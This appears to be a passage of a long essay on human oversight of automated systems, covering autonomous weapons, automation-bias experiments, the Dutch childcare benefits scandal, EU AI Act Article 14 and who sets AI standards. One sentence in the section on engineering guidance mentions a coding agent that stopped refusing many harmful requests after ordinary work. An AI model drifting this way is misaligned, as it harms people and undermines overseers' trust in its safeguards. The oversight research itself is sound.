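Davidovic's proposal settles the dispute over the car. If the purpose of control is to protect the cyclist, the override has to wait. However, her purposes can conflict, just as Robbins's readings do. A parole board that decides every case itself for the sake of dignity may make more mistakes than one that usually follows the program, and someone has to choose between dignity and accuracy. That is still progress, because the board would be arguing about what matters instead of what a phrase means. The last purpose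 is strange because an official who only presses a button when a computer prompts her could fully serve it, as long as the public didn't know how little she did. Davidovic includes it without claiming that it is a good reason for control.

The confusion among diplomats may be smaller than it looks. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), Ekelhof herself found many parallels between "meaningful human control" and competing terms, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and thought that most disputes were about marginal points.

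Even when people agree on what "meaningful human control" means, some object that the phrase adds nothing to existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the laws of war already require commanders to gather information about a target and a weapon's effects. But a design requirement would also place a duty on the engineers, who decide whether the weapon will give commanders the information they need.

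### Control in the organisation

Ekelhof's main objection is that people in the debate look for control in the wrong place. She examined how air forces carry out ordinary attacks. In one case, a pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before takeoff, specialists describe the target, work out its coordinates, estimate the likely harm to civilians, and recommend the number and type of bombs. The pilot flies within range and approves the release time suggested by the onboard computer, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. The pilot never sees the compound and can't judge the damage afterwards.

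This pilot has little more control than the button-pusher whom Roff and Moyes described, although the attack involves no autonomous weapon. Most of the people who controlled the attack did so from the ground, hours earlier. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in such operations.

Her example shows that a requirement aimed only at the operator would miss most of the control that armed forces have. The example is less reassuring about autonomous weapons, because in it the specialists chose the particular compound. If they had launched a weapon that searches for compounds of a certain kind, nobody in the organisation would have chosen the one it hit. The planners would have controlled the result only as far as they understood what would trigger a match.

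Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also looks beyond the operator. Engineers and soldiers usually understand control as the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Verdiesen argues that people lose this power once they launch an autonomous weapon, so she wants to add oversight by institutions. Her framework has three layers (the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern both), each divided into the periods before, during and after deployment. This gives nine places to look for missing controls.

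Verdiesen applies the framework to a drone that protects soldiers while they clear bombs from a road. Its planners have barred it from a restricted zone and given it options for attacking when it recognises a threat. She models the planning before the flight and the evaluation after it, using observable criteria. A reviewer could, for example, compare the drone's route with the boundary of the zone.

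Designers still have plenty to do, because the reviewer can check the drone's route only if they made the drone record it. Checking whether something that moved behind a rock was a threat would be much harder. "Threat" is an evaluative term, and if the drone learned to apply it from examples, the record may show only that it applied the label. Reviewers can find that a drone broke a rule people can state, but they can't get the rule from the record if nobody has stated one, as nobody had for Amazon's hiring tool.

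The Lieber Institute article *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* makes the related point that the operator comes to a weapon after it has been designed and can influence it only in ways the design allows. The same is true of the organisation around her.

### Limits set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that some definitions of control are so strict that they amount to "bans in disguise". He is concerned with off-the-loop weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. A rule that a person must control every attack as it happens would forbid all such weapons. It would also forbid many existing missile defences, which have to fire before anyone could approve the shot. Even a shell that scatters smaller bombs might break the rule if each bomb counts as a separate attack.

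The charge that a control requirement is a disguised ban doesn't fit everyone. Human Rights Watch has openly called for a ban. Roff and Moyes allow one attack to include many strikes. In an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff also denies that Moyes's original arguments required physical control over a weapon. She understands human control as the whole set of structures people create to manage war.

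Wood argues that people can control an off-the-loop weapon by limiting it beforehand. He assumes they are trying to obey the law. Some limits come from the hardware, since a drone with a five-mile range will not attack a city fifty miles away. Others come from the time and place of the attack. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. They can also set its targeting parameters, for instance by requiring a match from all its sensors before it strikes or by giving it a list of markings it must never attack.

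Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks that people need to be only in the policy loop. Setting the rules is a form of control over standards, so Wood gives up some control over the weapon's operation but asks for more control over the standards it follows.

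Wood then distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which she offloads it. Suppose an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and knows how to use a weapon that can do it. Each vehicle it hits is one she wanted to hit, so the weapon extends her will. Software that only recommends targets can leave her with less control, because an officer who sees its recommendation first, and trusts it more than herself, may stop making moral choices at all. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this. Still, his distinction reverses the usual ranking, because an unsupervised weapon may be under human control while a program that needs an officer's signature for every strike is not.

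#### The thermostat

Wood also uses everyday devices to argue against tracking, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons. He imagines a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts his office to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, but a colleague who could become ill from the cold is coming to a meeting. The thermostat has failed to respond to a moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood insists that he still controls the thermostat and that he is at fault for forgetting his colleague.

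Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that Wood is part of the system. He would have changed the setting if he had remembered his colleague, so he and the thermostat together can respond to that reason. But if he can change the setting only in the early morning and first hears about the visit at noon, he knows the reason and can't act on it. He controls the thermostat in the sense that he chose to rely on it, but he has lost control of the temperature.

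The two sides disagree partly about what people are supposed to control. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. The campaigners wanted control over attacks, and where the bullets land is the most important part of an attack.

#### Limits the user cannot interpret

Wood's argument is most convincing when a user can tell how each limit will apply. If a weapon detects targets by their noise and weight, an officer can work out what else is loud and heavy and keep the weapon away from it. Suppose engineers replace its sensors with a camera and a program trained on photographs to recognise tanks. The officer sets the weapon to strike only when the program gives at least 90 per cent confidence that the target is a tank, but she doesn't know which features the program responds to. If most of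 the tanks in the photographs were muddy, it may give a muddy tractor 97 per cent and a clean tank only 92 per cent. If she then raised the limit to 95 per cent, the weapon would no longer strike the tank but would still strike the tractor.

Wood could say that this officer lacks control because she doesn't understand the weapon well enough. He requires users to be able to foresee roughly what a system will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. But this program stopped learning before launch, and the officer may understand it as well as anyone in her army. If she lacks control, Wood's defence covers fewer weapons than it appears to. He also writes that people still control potentially unpredictable systems, and that the unpredictability is more a sign that they may be failing to limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. On that view the officer has control, but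 control no longer depends on foresight, and it is hard to see why anyone should want it so much.

Evaluative instructions are another difficult case. An officer might order a weapon to destroy every vehicle that is behaving in a threatening way. She has set a rule in advance, as Wood recommends, but she has still offloaded the judgement, because the weapon's program determines which behaviour is threatening. Similarly, a recruiter who asks a program for the five best applicants has left "best" to the program, whereas one who asks for every applicant with a welding certificate and three years' experience is extending her will. The difference is whether the user has stated a criterion whose application she can predict, which setting a parameter does not guarantee.

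### When control costs too much

Another objection is that human control makes some systems worse. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that machines should take over the tasks they perform better than people. She proposes "meaningful human certification". *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes one version, in which a senior person makes the strategic decision to attack and a weapon that has proved better than people at engaging targets carries out the attack.

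Calvert replies that certification is a form of human control, since the certifier is a responsible person who understands the system. He also notes that engineers have no established way to test such weapons thoroughly for both wrong actions and failures to act. Certification is also difficult because the certifier needs a list of right answers. She can judge a missile defence by counting the missiles that got through, but for a program that decides who urgently needs a flat, whoever wrote the list would be setting the city's housing policy.

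A person in control of a technology can also use it for bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses her weapon to commit a war crime, but few defenders of control treat it as the only requirement.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which most writers treat as defects that control should remove. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may feel guilty for years whatever she does, and one family may blame her. People can pretend that such a choice has a right answer, accept the responsibility and its burden, or delegate the choice. Delegating to another person only moves the burden, but a machine has no conscience, so Danaher thinks that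 handing it some tragic choices could spare people that burden.

Ruth Chang argues almost the reverse, that machines should hand hard choices back to people. The two arguments are easier to reconcile if they apply to different kinds of choice. A patient who chooses between a longer life and less pain is deciding what kind of life to have, and he would lose something if a machine made the choice for him. The doctor with one ventilator is choosing between other people and may gain nothing from having to do it herself.

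Even so, a hospital has to decide how the machine will choose. If it programs a lottery, or a preference for the patient more likely to survive, the people who approved that rule are responsible for it. The doctor avoids blame for the individual choice, but people still control the standard. That seems the best version of Danaher's proposal. A worse version would let a hospital that could have bought another ventilator call the choice tragic and say that nobody was to blame.

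### Attempts at engineering guidance

Researchers have tried to write guidance exact enough to answer these objections, and the most precise examples each cover a single field. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for instance, express their graded scale of control over weapons as "if-then" rules. These rules remove much of the vagueness. They also partly answer Wood's charge and allow for the drawbacks of control, because a ship's missile defence can qualify for lighter supervision.

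Jonathan Kwik's 2022 paper *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* is also about weapons. Its framework connects the weapon and its surroundings to the operator, whom it treats as the main human agent. This makes "meaningful human control" less vague by choosing one meaning of "human". Calvert finds it striking that the framework includes no other people, although many others can influence a weapon. The framework therefore does little to meet Ekelhof's objection.

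In 2024, Calvert and colleagues proposed a way to score how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. Engineers could use these scores to compare two designs. However, the scores concern tracing, so a car could score well and still respond to the wrong reasons. The scores also cannot show whether more control would make the car safer, which Cummings would want to know.

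The same researchers describe how people can change a car's behaviour over time. Designers, regulators and the wider society do this from a distance by explicitly updating the system, while drivers do it from close by as training and experience improve their handling of the car. This account answers Ekelhof's objection better than Kwik's framework does, because it gives the organisation a definite task. A company that adopted it would have to say who may revise the car's criteria and how a revision reaches the road, which bears directly on control over standards. But Calvert also assumes that a car that uses AI will learn to follow human reasons better over time. It seems unwise to rely on this, given the coding agent that stopped refusing many harmful requests after three rounds of ordinary work.

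Kars Alfrink's framework for contestable AI also includes the people a system evaluates. Designers who follow it provide safeguards against harmful behaviour, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It supports democratic engagement, an item on Davidovic's list, more than the other guidance does. It applies mainly to systems that make decisions about people, and Calvert points out that it does not explicitly address building human reasons into a system.

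Calvert's 2025 framework is meant for any autonomous system. It divides a system into parts and matches each part with those who can influence it, from the operator to distant institutions. Calvert leaves each industry to work out the detailed conditions for its products. Some division of labour like this is probably unavoidable, because a surgical robot and a hiring program have little in common. But it brings back part of the original problem, because a company that fills in the details can choose the reading of "human" that suits it best.

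## Evidence on how well people supervise automated systems

Guidance such as Calvert's ends by assigning control to particular people. Decades before anyone demanded meaningful human control, psychologists were asking whether people can do such jobs. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that engineers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually consist of watching the machine and taking over if it fails.

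Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output in a few smooth steps, but after months of only watching, she may overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. She also doesn't know the current state of the process well enough. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned on manual plants, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

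A recent medical study is consistent with this worry. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible bowel growths. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

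Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without thinking about them.

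Bainbridge also argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster and take more into account than a person can, so nobody can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. A supervisor can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the supervisor has no sound basis for judging that either. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", which seems too strong where the supervisor has independent evidence, like a guard who can see the gun that a camera has detected. Her claim is more plausible when the computer applies a label such as "suspicious".

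Her remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift and having computers make decisions by methods and at speeds that people can follow. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without adequately checking its output. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the system.

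*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

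Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the aid helped on the 88 events it handled correctly, where students with it gave about 83 correct responses and those without it gave about 72. On the 12 events where it failed, Skitka's figures imply fewer than 6 correct responses with the aid and nearly 12 without it. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, by 88.67 to 83.68. Whether they were safer depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

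Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Holding supervisors accountable may not prevent this. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had imposed it, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. It is much easier for an organisation to name someone as responsible for a system than to make her feel accountable for it.

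Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make both commission errors (following a wrong instruction from an automated system) and omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Trained people can check each instruction the system gives, but when it fails to flag a problem, there is no instruction to prompt a check.

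### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After each answer, most participants received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not directly measure error.

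Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is a sensible response.

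The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. It did not assign people to West Point at random, and the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is little better than guessing between two answers. Members of the public therefore had reason to doubt themselves. The model adjusts for practice scores, but not for whatever leads someone to become a cadet.

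Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret. It is based on roughly as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, it counts people who kept a right answer as having rejected correct advice.

### Reviewing people and patients

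Recruiters and lenders have no guide to check their decisions against, as someone identifying an aircraft by the shape of its wings does. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) found that they followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair.

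Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar result in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Unlike a recruiter who receives only a shortlist, these participants could at least see the applicants the AI had not recommended.

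Supervision has worked better where people had information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computed risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could often tell when a score did not fit the case.

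Doctors working with AI can also do better than doctors alone. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software sent most scans to a single radiologist and highlighted suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. No group had its scans read by software alone, so it is not possible to tell from the trial how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught.

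*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, people will add less to the accuracy of single decisions as AI improves, except where they know something that it doesn't.

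### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax agency used a risk model that learned from earlier cases to score parents' claims for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority judged this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

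A family that could not prove it had paid its own share of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and many debts ran to tens of thousands of euros. The agency wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

Officials failed to correct many individual outputs. Someone who opens a file because a computer flagged it as risky, without knowing why, is likely to look for faults until she finds one. More time, better information and the kind of defeaters that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose might have helped officials clear honest parents.

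But even perfect reviewing would have left the risk criteria in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 Dutch applicants and 1,000 foreign applicants make claims, and that one claim in ten in each group contains a mistake. The model sends 100 Dutch claims and 300 foreign ones for review, and does no better than chance at finding mistakes within each group. Officials who never make an error will find 10 mistakes among the Dutch claims and 30 among the foreign ones. Three times as many foreign families have to repay, although both groups made mistakes equally often. Officials would see the same rate of mistakes in both sets of reviewed claims, and no single file would reveal the problem. They would have to compare the reviewed claims with the unreviewed ones to find it.

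The model was only part of the affair. The agency also investigated whole childcare businesses that it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to their customers. It read the law strictly, so that a family could lose a full year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. An official who applied the rule correctly could therefore still ruin a family that had made a genuine mistake.

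In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the agency's harsh treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the agency, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Inattention was therefore only part of the failure, because Palmen saw what was wrong but had no power to change it.

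In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the scandal. The civil servants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Nor were they more likely to follow the advice when it matched an ethnic stereotype, as members of the public had been in an earlier experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

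### Oversight as cover

If supervisors often fail, requiring human supervision may be harmful as well as ineffective. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot reliably provide the supervision these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a risk model that the public might otherwise reject by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and it can blame that official if the model goes wrong.

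Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it. This approach fits the mixed evidence better than a general rule for or against human review. Allegheny County might pass this test, while a company whose recruiters followed biased recommendations would fail. The tests would cost money, and the county would have to repeat them whenever the software or staff changed much.

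In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a supervisor, absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. She named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Writers on the responsibility gap fear that nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas Elish is concerned with people who take more blame than their control warrants.

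The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a difficult example. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The driver had no say in how the software treated pedestrians, but she could have braked and had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

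Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that weapon interfaces narrow their operators' moral agency before any question of blame arises. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she starts from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. She doubts that operators' decisions are really their own when software finds the targets. Under time pressure, people rely on quick, automatic reasoning that ignores doubt and missing evidence. Operators do not know what data lies behind a recommendation, and the machine may act too quickly for them to intervene.

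Schwarz's example is the US Army's ATLAS project, in which software gives a tank crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. A crew member could still spare someone out of pity, but the list steers her toward choosing a target quickly instead of asking whether to attack. She would also find it harder to question the software than a commander whose background and prejudices she knew. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help, but points out that frequent software updates could prevent operators from learning how a system behaves.

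Schwarz draws on earlier research and does not test any operators herself. The West Point results count somewhat against her argument, because the cadets often resisted bad advice under time pressure. But the cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, and a tank crew might have nothing similar to check against. People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner after overruling a computer that had correctly identified it as civilian.

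### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

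Nobody has to comply with the duty yet. It was due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Some of Article 14 fits the evidence well. It places duties on the designers, who decide what a supervisor can see, and giving Dutch officials a score with no explanation would be hard to reconcile with it. The provision on awareness looks weaker, since training people about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment. Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The crews in that experiment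 did no better than individuals, but they watched one screen together. The Act requires separate checks, which may work better if neither person knows the other's answer.

Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, point out that earlier EU laws required human control without defining it. They think the AI Act goes much further, but it still leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which private bodies draw up by consensus. Companies can choose whether to follow these standards, but the law presumes that those following the officially recognised ones comply with it. Much therefore depends on whether the standards require evidence that supervisors catch errors, because Article 14 itself does not require the testing that Green calls for.

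Nearly all the powers the article lists concern how a system is operated. A Dutch official with all of them could have disregarded a parent's score or stopped the model, but the article would not have entitled her to remove nationality from the model's indicators. If she had noticed the problem, she might have reported it as an anomaly. Other parts of the Act set duties on training data and risk management, but mainly for the companies that supply the systems.

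### What the experiments do not test

The experiments show that people supervising automated systems often miss what the machine misses and follow some of its mistakes, but they do better when they have independent information and practice at the task. How well they control a system's operation therefore depends on how their supervision is arranged, and an organisation can measure this.

The experiments show much less about control over standards, because the researchers had to fix the right answers in advance to count errors. Skitka's students could not argue that a gauge's danger zone was in the wrong place, and the cadets had no say in what made an aircraft an enemy. The hiring experiments are more relevant, since the AI's criterion was faulty and most participants followed it. But their task was to choose among applicants, and they were neither asked to examine the criterion nor able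 to change it.

A direct test would give a team several months of a system's decisions, including the cases it had screened out, with a bad criterion hidden among good ones. Researchers could record whether the team noticed the criterion, agreed that it was wrong and managed to have it changed. They could also vary the team's authority, which no experiment described here did. In the Dutch case, a regulator investigated the model as a whole and established that the nationality indicator was unlawful. Amazon's engineers could find their program's preference for men only by looking beyond individual ratings. These are only two cases, but in both, people learned about the standard by studying the system instead of approving its outputs one at a time.

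## Who gets to set the standards

The Dutch tax agency controlled at least part of the standard in its risk model. Its staff could have removed the nationality indicator at any time, but the parents whose claims the model scored had no way to do so. The term "human control" doesn't specify which humans should have control, so it covers a standard that one company or agency sets for everybody, even if most of the people affected have no say.

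Engineers often cannot avoid choosing between people by having a machine learn what everybody wants. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) explain why in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, where they distinguish normative uncertainty, in which a machine has yet to learn how it should behave, from normative indeterminacy, in which people have not agreed on how it should behave. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot. If the staff always walk on the left of the corridor, the robot can learn this by watching them. But if nurses want it to wait for every patient and managers want its deliveries on time, it cannot learn which should come first by watching them for longer.

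Choices like this come up throughout development. Somebody decides whether the robot detects that a patient is unsteady on her feet, how many seconds of delay are worth a lower risk of bumping into her, and who hears complaints. Dobbe and colleagues borrow Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, which she developed for one person choosing. They argue that the choice becomes political when groups with different interests and unequal power face it, and that developers should not make it for the other groups. Developers should instead look for such choices early and set up channels through which the people affected can help settle them. This is sensible, but the developer still decides whom to ask, and if it asks only the managers, it will hear that deliveries should be on time.

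### Four claims to authority

A company that designs a system usually understands it best, can correct it quickly and may have to answer in court if the system causes harm. These are good reasons to let the company decide how to meet a standard, but weaker reasons to let it choose the standard. A carmaker's engineers know how hard a car can brake on a wet road, but they can't work out from that how much risk a cyclist should bear to save a passenger's time. Customers who dislike the company's answer can buy a different car, but the cyclist doesn't have that option because she isn't a customer.

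Users have a strong claim to set the standards that concern their own lives. Nobody has a better right, for example, to decide what makes a job good for them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's guidelines in which someone asks a language model to compare job offers. The model may apply priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them.

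The claim is weaker when other people bear the risk. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that Americans approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, but would rather buy cars that protected their passengers. If every owner could choose the setting, pedestrians' safety would depend on what people want in their own cars rather than on what they approve of in general.

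States can bind both companies and users. A legislature can protect pedestrians by setting one rule for all cars, and voters who dislike the rule can elect someone else. But a state agency used nationality to score Dutch applicants, and many governments don't answer to voters. A government can control a standard completely and still use it for persecution. A state's authority also largely ends at its border, while a language model may have users in a hundred countries.

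The people a system affects can claim a say in its standards because they live with the results. They also know things that designers miss. For example, a wheelchair user knows how long she needs to cross a road. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. A hiring program affects the applicants it rejects, those it selects, their future colleagues and the company's customers. If all of them vote on the criteria, people with little at stake can easily outvote the rejected applicants.

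### Crash decisions in automated cars

All four groups have some claim to decide how an automated car should behave when it can't avoid a crash. Suppose the brakes fail, and the car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Such dilemmas are rare, but ordinary driving involves milder versions of them. A car that moves out to give a cyclist more room comes closer to the oncoming traffic, so its programming divides risk between the cyclist and the passenger.

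Edmond Awad, Rahwan and colleagues built a website in 2016 to find out what the public wanted, and reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). In each session, a visitor saw 13 pairs of pictures, each pair showing two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash, and clicked on the outcome she preferred. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The choices let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected whom people spared. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

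The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Western" one made up mainly of North America and much of Europe. It was strongest in a "Southern" cluster of Latin American countries and places with French influence, where people also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Participants from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured saving people of high status.

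Germany's transport minister had already appointed an ethics commission of 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers and engineers, which published 20 rules in June 2017. One rule strictly prohibits choosing victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, but accepts that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. In 2021 the German parliament added the ban on weighing lives by personal features to its road traffic law.

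The commission agreed with the website's visitors that people come before animals, but the ban conflicts with the visitors' preference for the young. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which gives children no priority will have to explain its reasons to the public and may face a strong backlash.

### Why a majority preference may lack authority

The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Few were older people, who would lose most from a preference for the young. Researchers could fix this with a better sample. They could also change the question, since the website gave participants no way to say that a car should ignore features such as sex and status. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in 2020, most people chose to treat lives equally.

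Even an accurate survey would not amount to a decision about which standards to set. The website's visitors gave no reasons, heard no opposing arguments and had little cause to think that any car would follow their choices. Someone who clicks on a picture after two seconds might choose differently after discussing it with someone else.

There are also things a majority has no right to decide. On average, participants preferred to save people of high status, such as executives, over homeless people. Suppose 80 per cent of a town wanted to program its cars this way. People who lose a vote usually have reason to accept the result, because the vote treated them as equals. A homeless man has no such reason to accept a rule under which his life counts for less. This argument doesn't clearly rule out a preference for the young. Everyone old was once young, so such a rule could treat people equally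 over their whole lives. The majority has a better claim to decide here, though the German commission evidently disagreed.

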